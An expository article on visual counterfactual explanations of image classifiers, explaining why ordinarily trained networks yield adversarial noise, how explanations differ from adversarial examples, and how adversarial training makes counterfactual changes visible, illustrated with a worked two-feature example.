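# Visual counterfactual explanations and the need for adversarially robust classifiers

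## Counterfactual explanations of image classifiers

A visual counterfactual explanation (VCE) is a slightly altered copy of an image that an image classifier assigns to a different class from the original. Researchers produce VCEs to find out what the classifier relies on. If a network classifies a photograph as a horse, but classifies a copy as a zebra when the only change is added black and white stripes, the stripes evidently matter to the decision. The technique is part of explainable AI, which tries to make the decisions of machine-learning systems intelligible to people. Developers use it to check whether a network has learned to recognize an object or only something that often appears beside it. It may also be useful in medicine. For example, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko et al., 2025) presents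 generated images of how a healthy eye would look with diabetic retinopathy.

Making a visual counterfactual explanation (VCE) means searching through possible images, and the result depends heavily on the classifier. With an ordinarily trained network, the search produces noise too faint to see, but with a network trained to resist such noise, it produces recognisable features of the new class. Much of the research on VCEs either uses this difference or tries to work around it.

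Saliency maps, a more familiar kind of explanation, highlight the regions of an image that weighed most in the decision. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) compared them with counterfactuals on chest X-rays, using a classifier that separated healthy lungs from lungs with pneumonia, which shows up as a cloudy opacity. On an X-ray that the classifier had labelled as pneumonia, two saliency methods, LIME and LRP, coloured in parts of the image. Viewers could see where the evidence lay but had to work out what about those regions mattered. The counterfactual showed the same chest with the opacity altered until the classifier's answer changed to "healthy". In a study with 118 participants, only eight of whom had experience in health care, those who saw counterfactuals formed a better idea of how the classifier worked than those who saw saliency maps, and also trusted it more.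 Trust alone is weak evidence that an explanation is good, since a misleading picture can inspire it too, but participants also had to predict the classifier's output on twelve X-rays, six of which it had got wrong.

### From pixels to confidences

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the much-used CIFAR10 dataset (ten classes, among them dog, cat and truck), has three colour values per pixel and so 3,072 numbers in all, each between 0 and 1. The network passes them through many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions and puts out one score for each class, the logit. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

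$$\hat p_s(x)=\frac{e^{f_s(x)}}{e^{f_1(x)}+e^{f_2(x)}+\dots+e^{f_K(x)}}$$

Here $f_s(x)$ is the logit of class $s$ for the image $x$, and $K$ is the number of classes. For example, logits of 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 0 for truck become confidences of 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent. The classifier picks the class with the highest confidence. The formula does not guarantee that a network is right 87 per cent of the time when its confidence is 87 per cent.

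After training, with the weights fixed, one can compute how fast the confidence in a chosen class changes with each of the image's 3,072 values. These rates form the gradient with respect to the image. It has the same shape as the image and gives the direction in which a small step raises the confidence fastest. Training uses the same calculus to adjust the weights while the images stay fixed. A counterfactual search instead changes the image in small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one.

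The search also needs a measure of how far it has strayed. For two images $x$ and $z$ with $d$ values each, the lp-distance is

$$\lVert x-z\rVert_p=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d}|x_i-z_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$, the lp-distance is the sum of the absolute changes, and with $p=2$ it is the Euclidean distance. The l-infinity-distance, the limit for large $p$, is the largest change to any single value. Suppose one edit changes a single value by 0.5 and another changes a hundred values by 0.05 each. Both have an l2-distance of 0.5, but the second edit is ten times larger than the first in l1 and ten times smaller in l-infinity. A limit on l1 therefore favours a few strong changes, while a limit on l-infinity allows faint changes everywhere. The set of all images within distance epsilon of $x$ is the lp-ball of radius epsilon around $x$.

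### Two ways to pose the search

Counterfactual explanation did not begin with images. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it for people on the receiving end of automated decisions. Their standard example is a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that the bank would have lent at £45,000. The applicant needs to know nothing about the inside of the model. What matters is the "closest possible world" in which the decision comes out differently, and Wachter and colleagues turned this into a minimisation:

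$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

The squared term is a loss that measures how far the model's output on the altered input $x'$ is from the desired output $y'$, and $d$ measures how far $x'$ is from the original $x$. In practice they solve for $x'$, raise lambda, and solve again until the output is close enough to the target. Work on images often attaches lambda to the distance instead. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, write the objective as

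$$\arg\min_{x'}\;L(t,f(x'))+\lambda\,d(x,x'),\qquad L(t,f(x'))=-\log\hat p_t(x')$$

where $t$ is the target class, the class into which the image is to move. The trade-off is the same, except that a large lambda now holds the result near the original.

Even with only three input variables, the search can return unrealistic inputs. Wachter and colleagues tried it on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance-exam score and race. Race was always 0 or 1 in the data, but the search returned meaningless values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they allowed only 0 and 1, the counterfactuals for black students always changed their race to white, which exposed the network's bias. Images have no such easy fix, because every value between 0 and 1 is a valid pixel value and no simple rule separates the combinations that depict something from those that do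 not.

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, posed the search differently. They fix in advance how much of the image may change and look for the most convincing result within that limit:

$$x^{(t)}=\arg\max_{z\in[0,1]^d,\;\lVert x-z\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\hat p_t(z)$$

The radius epsilon, called the budget, is the maximum distance between the original image and the counterfactual. Boreiko and colleagues adopted this form because lambda has no direct interpretation. Lambda sets the trade-off between loss and distance, and the same value can leave one image almost unchanged and transform another, depending on how steeply the classifier's confidence changes around each. On CIFAR10, an l2-budget of 3, spread evenly, lets each of the 3,072 values change by about 0.054, or 14 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Using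 the same budget for two classifiers makes their results comparable, because the same maximum distance applies to both.

The budget form, however, returns the image in the ball classified most confidently as the target class, not the nearest image of that class, so the result may lie well past the point at which the decision flips. A budget can also be too small, as in a test by Boreiko and colleagues where it was not enough to turn a paddle into a bearskin hat. They think it is best to let the user watch the image change as epsilon grows.

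The target may also be the class that the classifier already predicts. The search then looks for the change that would raise the classifier's confidence in that class, within a set limit on how much the image can change. Without this approach, a search for the nearest image with that label would return the original. Augustin, Meinke and Hein use this to examine mistakes. For a photograph of a dog that all their networks misclassified, they show one series of images that moves towards "dog" and another that moves further into the wrong class. The second series shows what the network had taken as evidence for its prediction.

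### Validity, closeness and realism

Researchers judge the resulting images by three criteria, set out in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022). Validity means that the classifier assigns the image to the target class with high confidence. Closeness means that the image differs from the original only as much as the change of class requires. For example, the meadow behind an animal should stay the same when the animal changes. Realism means that the result looks like a natural image. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms validity, proximity and plausibility for the same criteria.

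The two objectives above both include validity and closeness, but neither includes realism, and most of the difficulty comes from this omission. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) includes realism as a constraint when it states the usual problem: minimise the distance, subject to a changed decision and to the image lying on the "data manifold", the set of realistic images. Nobody has a formula for that set, so in practice a generative model (a network that produces realistic images) has to stand in for it.

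Bender and colleagues also warn against valuing the three demands for their own sake. They argue that an ugly counterfactual that exposes the features a classifier uses is more useful than an attractive one that hides them. If a classifier relies on the background, a faithful explanation has to show that. They also question strict closeness. When a portrait is on the border between "smiling" and "serious", the smallest change that flips the decision may be a faint mixture of unrelated pixels, while a pronounced change to the mouth would be easier to understand. This seems right, since the aim is to inspect the classifier.

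Validity and closeness are easy to measure. *DocVCE* (2025), a method for scanned documents, checks how reliably the images reach the target label and computes l1- and l2-distances to the originals. For realism it uses the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), as does *DifCluE* (2025), another method for generating counterfactuals. FID compares two sets of images. A standard network, Inception-v3, converts every image into a list of features, and each set then has a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of those features:

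$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID means that the two sets of images are more alike. Boreiko and colleagues point out that a VCE method that barely alters real photographs therefore scores very well, because the photographs were real to begin with. For this reason they also start from out-of-distribution images, which do not come from the distribution of the training images and need a substantial change before they look as if they did. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, they searched within an l1.5-ball. With ordinary test photographs as the starting point, the FID was 9.4 for a standard network and 8.4 for an adversarially trained one (a network trained on the worst small perturbations of its images), a small difference. With out-of-distribution images, it was 50.3 for the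 standard network and 24.3 for the adversarially trained one.

### Comparing confidences across models

Validity depends on the classifier's confidence, and a confidence of 90 per cent may not mean the same for two different networks. A classifier is calibrated if its confidences match how often it is right. The expected calibration error measures the mismatch. To compute it, one sorts held-out images into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of images in each bin. Temperature calibration reduces this error by dividing all logits by a single number $T$ before the softmax, with $T$ chosen to minimise the error. In the example with dog, cat and truck, $T=2$ lowers the confidence in "dog" from 86.7 to 66.5 per cent. The order of the classes stays the same, so the accuracy does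 not change.

The corrections can be large. On CIFAR10, Augustin, Meinke and Hein found that their ordinary network was overconfident and needed a temperature of 1.61. One of their robust networks, trained partly on out-of-distribution images, was so underconfident that it needed a temperature of 0.43, and its calibration error before the correction was 26.1 per cent. Without calibration, differences between the confidences that two such networks give to their counterfactuals would mostly reflect differences in scale. Even a calibrated confidence is not the probability that a VCE really shows the target class, because calibration uses held-out images that are ordinary photographs, unlike VCEs.

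### Counterfactual or adversarial example

Wachter and colleagues noticed that computer-vision researchers already had algorithms for finding counterfactuals and were using them to fool classifiers. An adversarial example is an image, within a small ball around the original, on which the classifier's decision changes although the true class plainly has not. A VCE also changes the decision, and differs only in that the true class changes too. The same search can produce either, and its result is not adversarial if it starts from a dog and arrives at something that people would call a cat.

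An adversarial example satisfies validity and closeness almost perfectly, but it explains nothing because it shows no visible feature of the target class. It looks realistic only because it still looks like the original photograph. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) tests for such cases by slightly blurring the supposed counterfactual, which destroys imperceptible changes, and measuring validity again. A steep drop suggests that the image was adversarial.

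Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under the worst perturbation within a given ball, so it is meaningful only when the ball is stated. The ordinary CIFAR10 network of Augustin, Meinke and Hein classified 96.2 per cent of unaltered test images correctly, but its robust accuracy was 0.0 per cent in an l2-ball of radius 0.5, which amounts to about two steps out of 255 per value if spread evenly. Such figures are upper bounds because they come from strong attacks, which cannot search the ball exhaustively and may miss a perturbation that causes an error.

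Augustin, Meinke and Hein concluded that visual counterfactual explanations (VCEs) made directly in image space require a robust classifier. If the search runs over pixel values with no generative model to keep it among realistic images, the classifier must be adversarially robust for the search to return a VCE instead of an adversarial example. Robustness does not guarantee a good explanation, however. Boreiko et al. and Oueslati et al. name generative models as the alternative to robustness. One example is a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step. Other methods, including the one in *Making Heads or Tails* (2022), restrict the search by replacing regions of the image with regions from a real photograph of the target class.

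## Why an ordinary classifier returns noise

When Wachter and colleagues published their objective in 2017, computer-vision researchers had been minimising almost the same expression for four years, for a different purpose. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted the smallest change $r$ that moves an image $x$ into a chosen class $l$:

$$\min_r\;\lVert r\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

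Here $f(x+r)$ is the class that the network picks for the altered image, and $m$ is the number of pixel values. Solving this exactly is too hard for a neural network, so they minimised a sum instead and searched for a value of $c$ at which the solution lands in class $l$:

$$c\,\lVert r\rVert+\mathrm{loss}_f(x+r,\,l)$$

With $x' = x+r$, the sum becomes a loss for the target class plus a weighted distance from the original. This is the objective Boreiko and colleagues use for visual counterfactual explanations, with $c$ in place of lambda. The budget form also corresponds to an attack, since security researchers call maximising the confidence in a chosen wrong class within an lp-ball a targeted attack. Augustin and colleagues compute their counterfactuals by running this attack.

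So whether the result explains anything depends on the network, not on the formula alone. Szegedy and colleagues altered randomly chosen pictures so that AlexNet, an early network for ImageNet photographs, classified them as "ostrich". The average change over 64 examples was 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The search finds a particular direction of change to which the network is sensitive. A small network with two hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits, misclassified every training image after targeted changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, but random noise five times as strong caused errors on only 5 per cent.

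Augustin and colleagues searched for counterfactuals on an ordinary network for two target classes. The confidence in each class immediately became very high, but the pictures gained only high-frequency noise, a speckle that varies from one pixel to the next. The problem was not limited to that photograph. Their ordinary networks for CIFAR100 and for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, were about as fragile as the one for CIFAR10, with a robust accuracy below 1 per cent in the same ball. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, still give this problem as the reason why counterfactuals are so hard to produce for vision models.

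### A classifier with two features

A classifier small enough to work out by hand behaves the same way. Suppose images differ in only two features. One, $u$, is easy to see, perhaps the outline of an animal. The other, $v$, is a fine grain too faint to notice. In the positive class, $u$ averages +1 and $v$ averages +0.02. In the negative class, the averages are −1 and −0.02. Within each class, $u$ and $v$ vary independently around these averages, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.005.

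The grain is fifty times fainter than the outline, but it is the better predictor because it varies much less relative to its average. Its average is four standard deviations from zero, while the outline's is two. Someone who judged by the outline alone would misclassify 2.3 per cent of the images, compared with about 3 in 100,000 for someone who could measure the grain.

For data of this kind, the best linear classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. That gives $1/0.25=4$ for $u$ and $0.02/0.000025=800$ for $v$:

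$$s(u,v)=4u+800v$$

The classifier predicts the positive class when the score is positive. Using both features reduces the error rate to about 4 in a million, so training for accuracy alone favors these weights.

Now take a typical positive image, $(1,\,0.02)$. Its score is $4+16=20$, and its distance from the boundary, where the score is zero, is

$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{4^2+800^2}}\approx 0.025$$

The shortest path to the boundary follows the direction of the weights. It lowers $v$ by about 0.025, from 0.02 to −0.005, and $u$ by only about 0.0001, so the outline barely changes. This explains the classifier faithfully, since four fifths of the score came from the grain. But a person comparing the two pictures sees no difference and learns nothing.

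A larger budget does not help. Even with a budget of 2, which is about the distance to a typical negative image, the search does not turn the outline round. The score still changes fastest along the weights, so the search uses nearly the whole budget on $v$, which ends up at −1.98, while $u$ falls by 0.01. The grain is now 99 times as strong as in a typical negative image and has become visible as noise, much like the speckle in the demonstration by Augustin and colleagues.

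In a real picture, a pattern spread over thousands of pixels can serve as $v$. Suppose a linear score gives each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR10 image a weight of +1 or −1. Shifting every value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight, less than three steps out of 255, raises the score by 30.7. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 moves it by only 1. The two-feature classifier has adversarial examples because its straight boundary runs close to the data in one direction. It has none of the "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues had pictured, which are so rare that random sampling would hardly ever hit them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, also points out that linear classifiers have adversarial examples, although many people had considered them a flaw of deep networks.

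### Do real images contain such features?

The example stipulates a faint feature that really does predict the class. Whether photographs have any is an empirical matter, and Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found a way to test it. They define a feature as any function $f$ from images to real numbers, scaled to mean zero and variance one. With the label $y$ equal to +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an adversary has made the worst change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$:

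$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

In the two-feature example, the outline has a correlation of 0.89 with the label, and the grain has a correlation of 0.97. If an adversary can change each image by up to 0.025, the outline's correlation drops to 0.87 and the grain's to −0.24, so the grain then points to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature like the grain useful but non-robust. Nothing in ordinary training discourages a classifier from relying on such features.

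They picked a random target class for each CIFAR10 training image, used an ordinary network to compute a small perturbation towards that class, and relabelled the perturbed image as the target. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "truck", though the only change to the image was noise too faint to see. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. It classified 63.3 per cent of them correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent for training on the original data and 10 per cent for guessing.

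A second version of the experiment rules out the possibility that faint traces of visible features helped the network. In this version, the target class followed from the original class by a fixed rule, so a network that learned from visible features would give the wrong answer. Accuracy still reached 43.7 per cent. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9 per cent in the first version and 64.4 per cent in the second. The networks could hardly have reached these accuracies unless the noise carried information about the classes that also holds for real photographs.

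Not all adversarial noise consists of faint predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a network learns nothing that carries over to ordinary images. Their own experiment shows that faint predictive features exist and that ordinary networks use them, but it does not show that a given pattern of noise consists of them.

### Adversarial examples that look like real images

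The search finds an image that changes the two-feature classifier's decision but is unlikely to come from either class. Its grain is five standard deviations from the positive class's average. It differs from the negative class's average by three standard deviations in grain and four in outline. The density of each class at that point is about 270,000 times lower than at the class's centre.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, 2018) measured this on images. They made a dataset of letters from 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, scaled, sheared and rotated, so they knew exactly which images the process could generate, and these images form the data manifold. They then searched for the image on the manifold nearest to each adversarial example, and it was almost always the original letter. The perturbation had therefore left the manifold nearly at a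 right angle. The result was the same on handwritten characters, where they could only approximate the manifold from neighbouring images.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, offers an explanation for the noise. The training images fill a tiny part of the space of all pixel combinations, and images of different classes lie far apart in that space. But the network assigns one of a few classes to every point, including points it was never trained on. A search for a nearby point with another label will therefore most likely end where the network extrapolates badly. Freiesleben supposes that many such points are realistic images that were missing from the training data. The measurements of Stutz and colleagues are evidence against this for ordinary attacks, at least on letters.

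They also found that realistic adversarial examples exist if one looks for them. They call an altered image $\tilde x$ an on-manifold adversarial example if the classifier's decision is wrong while the original class $y$ remains the most probable one under the true data distribution:

$$f(\tilde x)\neq y\quad\text{but}\quad p(y\mid\tilde x)>p(y'\mid\tilde x)\;\text{ for all }y'\neq y$$

To find an adversarial example on the manifold of real images, Stutz and colleagues encoded an image as a short list of numbers with a generative model trained only on that image's class. They changed the numbers slightly to maximise the classifier's loss, then decoded the result. Since the model was trained on only one class, the decoded picture should still belong to it. The changes affected recognisable features rather than adding speckle. A handwritten 8 lost its tail, and a pullover lost its collar. Such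 images were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, and because the generative models were imperfect, some lay a little off the true manifold. Stutz and colleagues regard them as ordinary generalisation errors, and training on them made the classifiers more accurate on normal test images.

The 8 without its tail is a useful test for any proposed distinction between explanations and attacks. Suppose removing the tail makes the network classify the image as another digit. People still see an 8, so the image is an adversarial example. But they can also see what changed, so it could count as an explanation too.

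### What separates an explanation from an attack

Wachter and colleagues saw DeepFool, an attack that seeks the smallest change needed to alter a classification, as "a counterfactual by a different name". They argued that its results explain nothing because it measures distance badly and its images do not come from a "possible world". They advised further research before relying on counterfactuals for natural images.

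Attacks tend to make tiny changes to many variables, but a person can take in only a few changes. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest the l1-distance, with the change in each variable divided by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely that variable ranges in the data. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) reply that sparse changes can be just as baffling. They cite an attack by Su and colleagues that, for most images, can produce at least one wrong class by changing a single pixel.

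The two-feature example supports them. Under the l1-distance, the search changes only the grain, the sparsest possible change. It still does so when each feature's change is divided by its median absolute deviation, about 1 for the outline and 0.02 for the grain. The scaled distance to the boundary is then 1.25 if only the grain changes, compared with 5 if only the outline changes, since $u$ would have to change by 5.

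A distance modelled on human eyesight might even make things worse. Freiesleben notes that adversarial images look almost identical to the originals, so any distance that agrees with human judgement must place them close together, and the search will keep returning them. A distance that assigns large values to faint changes that alter the classification would help. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, build one from the features of robust networks and maintain, against Browne and Swift, that the right metric can separate counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. The choice of distance therefore matters a great deal in practice, but sparseness does not distinguish the two, since the missing tail is a compact, visible change that the l1-distance does not rule out.

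The appeal to possible worlds looks more promising. In *Generative Example-Based Explanations*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) turn it into a definition. A counterfactual explanation must be close to the original, fall in the target class, and have a probability density under the data distribution of at least some threshold. An adversarial example meets the first two conditions and differs only in having a density below the threshold. The true density is unknown, so Vaeth and colleagues estimate it with a generative model, by how many more bits the model needs to encode the new image than the original.

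Browne and Swift object that adversarial images do exist in the world, since people have printed them, photographed them with poor cameras and still fooled the network. This slightly misses the point, because Wachter and colleagues were asking whether an image resembles natural ones, and printing speckled noise doesn't make it look more natural. The 8 without its tail is a better objection. It is realistic, close to the original and classified under the new label, so by the definition of Vaeth and colleagues it is a counterfactual explanation and cannot be an adversarial example, even though it plainly fools the network. Zaher and colleagues reject the realism criterion for the same reason.

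Browne and Swift propose that whether a change to the input explains a decision depends on what the changed variables mean. A loan applicant understands what a higher income is, but a slightly different redness in one pixel means nothing to anyone. They say that a list of pixel values and a list of incomes and ages are mathematically the same sort of object, so improving the computation will not supply the missing meaning. They would look for it inside the network. If one hidden unit responded to hubcaps, an explanation might be that the picture would have been classified as a car instead of a building if the hubcap unit had been at 0.87 instead of 0.32. They concede that this example is contrived. Researchers have found units that respond to cats, foxes and cars alike, and others with no recognisable meaning.

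Browne and Swift are right that an explanation has to make sense to a person, but they are wrong to look for meaning in the individual variables. A picture can show a missing tail even if no single pixel means anything. Freiesleben points to methods that produce intelligible counterfactuals for images, and also to attacks on data whose variables are meaningful. A loan applicant who claims two more pets than she owns, because the bank's model rewards pets, deceives the model by changing a variable that everyone understands. Browne and Swift's criterion gives a mixed verdict on the tailless 8. The change makes sense to a viewer, which counts towards explanation, but the variables are pixels, which counts against it.

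Freiesleben distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples by whether the model's new label has to be wrong. A counterfactual is the closest input to which the model gives a different label, whether or not that label is correct. An adversarial example is any input within a chosen distance to which the model gives a different and incorrect label. A classifier that is right about every image that has a correct label would therefore still have counterfactuals, such as the nearest 9 to a given 3, but no adversarial examples. The explanation itself is a presentation of the counterfactual that a person can understand.

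This definition handles the 8 better than the other proposals do. The 8 is adversarial because the network misclassifies it, and if no closer image changes the decision, it can also be a counterfactual without contradiction. But Freiesleben admits that correct labels are expensive to obtain or unknown. An unrealistic input may not have a correct label at all.

Whether an image counts as adversarial also depends on who decides its correct class. The classifier in the two-feature example is the best possible one, so the negative class really is more probable just past the boundary, and the image is not adversarial by the definition of Stutz and colleagues. A human judge would see the unchanged outline and say that the classifier had been fooled. Augustin and colleagues appeal to an oracle that would "unambiguously" give the image its old class. That is good enough for clear photographs, but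 in this example the more probable class is not the one a person would choose.

Freiesleben's second difference is closeness: an attacker can change the input a little more than necessary, but unnecessary changes make an explanation misleading. If a loan applicant receives a counterfactual in which both her income and her gender differ, and only income mattered, she will wrongly conclude that the bank discriminates. The results of the budget form may lie well past the boundary, so they are not counterfactuals in the strict sense. Freiesleben considers this the minor difference and allows that such results may still be relevant explanations. That seems reasonable for images, provided the viewer remembers that some of the visible change may have been unnecessary.

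None of this tells a programmer which algorithm produces which kind of result. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the algorithms directly. Near a given input they approximate the model by a linear score $f(x)=w^\top x+b$. With a squared l2-distance and a target score $s$, the change made by Wachter's method works out as the first expression below, and a step of DeepFool as the second:

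$$\delta_{\mathrm{W}}=\frac{s-f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2+\lambda}\,w,\qquad \delta_{\mathrm{DF}}=-\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w$$

Both changes are parallel to the weight vector $w$. With $s=0$ they differ only by the $\lambda$ in the denominator, and they coincide as $\lambda$ goes to zero. Pawelczyk and colleagues give a finite $\lambda$ for exact agreement, but their formula yields agreement only in this limit. For the image $(1,\,0.02)$, the change in the limit is the same as before, 0.025 in the grain and almost none in the outline. The attack by Carlini and Wagner also moves along $w$, by a length that depends on its own trade-off constant. Pawelczyk and colleagues derive upper bounds on the distance between the solutions, which shrink as the input approaches the boundary.

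They checked the limits on three tables of personal data: census records for predicting income, criminal records for bail decisions, and credit applications. All the limits held. They also ranked the variables by how much each method changed them, then correlated the rankings. For a neural network on the bail data, the correlation was 0.97 between two methods that don't use a generative model, Wachter's method for explanations and DeepFool for attacks. It was 1.00 between two that do, C-CHVAE for explanations and NAE for attacks. Correlations between methods with and without a generative model were only 0.65 to 0.71. So the rankings depended on whether a method used a generative model, and hardly at all on whether it was designed for explanations or attacks.

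Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that two methods of the second kind, C-CHVAE and NAE, have the same objective if they share a generator and may change every variable, which explains why they agree. Either method may return the tailless 8. However, the researchers used no images in their experiments and did not assess whether the new labels were correct, so the experiments do not show which results would mislead anyone.

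The dispute is easier to resolve if we ask separately whether the classifier has made a mistake and whether a person can see what swayed it. Invisible speckle causes a mistake without showing a person why, whereas a dog convincingly redrawn as a cat shows what changed the class and involves no mistake. The tailless 8 is a mistake with a visible cause. So would be a photograph whose class changed because the search had added a watermark, and that picture would be very useful to a developer. Freiesleben's criterion identifies attacks well enough, but for explanations the visible change matters more.

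### Is the noise the true explanation?

The speckle may simply be the correct explanation. If an ordinary network relies on patterns that people cannot see, a faithful explanation should consist of those patterns, and a method that produces a recognizable picture of a cat instead leaves out what the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues argue that methods that impose assumptions about what an explanation should look like hide features that are meaningful to the network, and that no explanation can be both faithful and intelligible as long as networks depend on non-robust features.

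This is true of the two-feature classifier. It gets four fifths of its score from the grain, so a counterfactual that mainly changed the outline would misrepresent it.

In real networks, the noise does not necessarily show what the network has learned. Nakkiran's construction means that some speckle carries no usable information about the class. Speckle may also be a poor rendering of features the network does use. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that robust and non-robust features are entangled in ordinary networks, and argues that the non-robust ones may be easier to interpret than the perturbations suggest. If so, another method might show those features more clearly. Neither point makes the noisy image a usable explanation.

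The better reply accepts the objection and changes the classifier so that it no longer depends on the invisible patterns, and a picture without them omits nothing it uses. Ilyas and colleagues themselves conclude that intelligible and faithful explanations depend on how the model is trained. Augustin and colleagues likewise say that the classifier should learn for itself which changes are meaningful, without a generative model to impose them. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) goes further and makes plausible counterfactuals a goal of training.

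The explanation now describes the new network, which may be less accurate. In the example, a classifier that used only the outline would misclassify 2.3 per cent of images instead of 4 in a million. The reply also doesn't help a hospital that already runs an ordinary network and wants to know why that network classified a scan as healthy. In that case the objection still holds, because whatever keeps the noise out of the picture may also keep out evidence on which the network relied.

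## How adversarial training makes the changes visible

The counterfactual search fails on an ordinary network because a cheap, invisible change nearly always flips the decision. Adversarial training (AT) removes that option by running the search during training. For each training image, the algorithm looks inside a small ball for the version that the current network classifies worst, and then trains the network to classify that version correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its usual form:

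$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of images $x$ with correct classes $y$, and $L$ is the same logarithmic loss as in the counterfactual search, now applied to the correct class. The inner maximum is an attack on the network. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images that the attack returns. With $\epsilon=0$, the whole formula describes ordinary training.

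If the loss is small for the worst $\delta$ in the ball, it is small for every other $\delta$ too. A network that solved the problem perfectly would therefore resist every attack inside the ball, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### One training step

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, trained a CIFAR10 network with an l2-ball of radius 0.5 and seven attack steps of length 0.1 per image. Each attack step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, moves the image a distance $\alpha$ along it, and brings the result back into the permitted set:

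$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\Big(x^k+\alpha\,\frac{g^k}{\lVert g^k\rVert_2}\Big),\qquad g^k=\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x^k,\,y)$$

The projection $\Pi$ shortens the perturbation to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer, and clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. Researchers call the procedure projected gradient descent (PGD), although here it increases the loss. For an l-infinity-ball, the step uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves by the same amount.

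The weights stay fixed during these seven steps. The algorithm then uses the perturbed image and the original label to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and changes the weights to reduce the loss. The next time training uses this photograph, the attack starts over against the new weights. Each update takes eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

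PGD may miss the worst point in the ball because the loss has many local maxima. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The maxima they found were far apart but had almost the same loss. The researchers conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find much worse points, but their experiments cannot rule out an isolated point with much higher loss.

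The search for a VCE uses the same kind of step as the training attack, but it raises the confidence in a chosen target class instead of lowering the confidence in the correct class, and it can move within a larger ball around the image. Adversarial training therefore repeats the start of the counterfactual search, each time making the easiest way of changing the decision less effective.

### The outline and the grain again

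In the two-feature classifier, the outline $u$ averages ±1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the much fainter grain $v$ averages ±0.02. Ordinary training gave $u$ a weight of 4 and $v$ a weight of 800.

Suppose an attacker may move each image by an l2-distance of up to 0.5. Reversing the grain takes only 0.04. Against the ordinary classifier, the attacker changes almost nothing but the grain, moving the typical positive image from $(1,\,0.02)$ to $(0.9975,\,-0.48)$. The outline barely changes, but the score falls from 20 to −380. With the usual loss for two classes, the weight update then adds a small multiple of this perturbed image to the weights, which raises the outline's weight and lowers the grain's. A typical negative image, attacked in the same way, produces the same update.

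The grain's weight does not fall all the way to zero. Fix the weight of the outline at 1 and call the weight of the grain $b$. An attack of length 0.5 lowers the score of a positive image by $0.5\sqrt{1+b^2}$, so the average score under attack is

$$1+0.02\,b-0.5\sqrt{1+b^2}$$

For small $b$, the grain adds $0.02b$ to the score, and the attacker gains about $0.25b^2$ from it. The average is highest at $b\approx0.04$, where it is 0.5, or one standard deviation above zero. This gives a robust accuracy of 84 per cent, the best a linear classifier can reach here.

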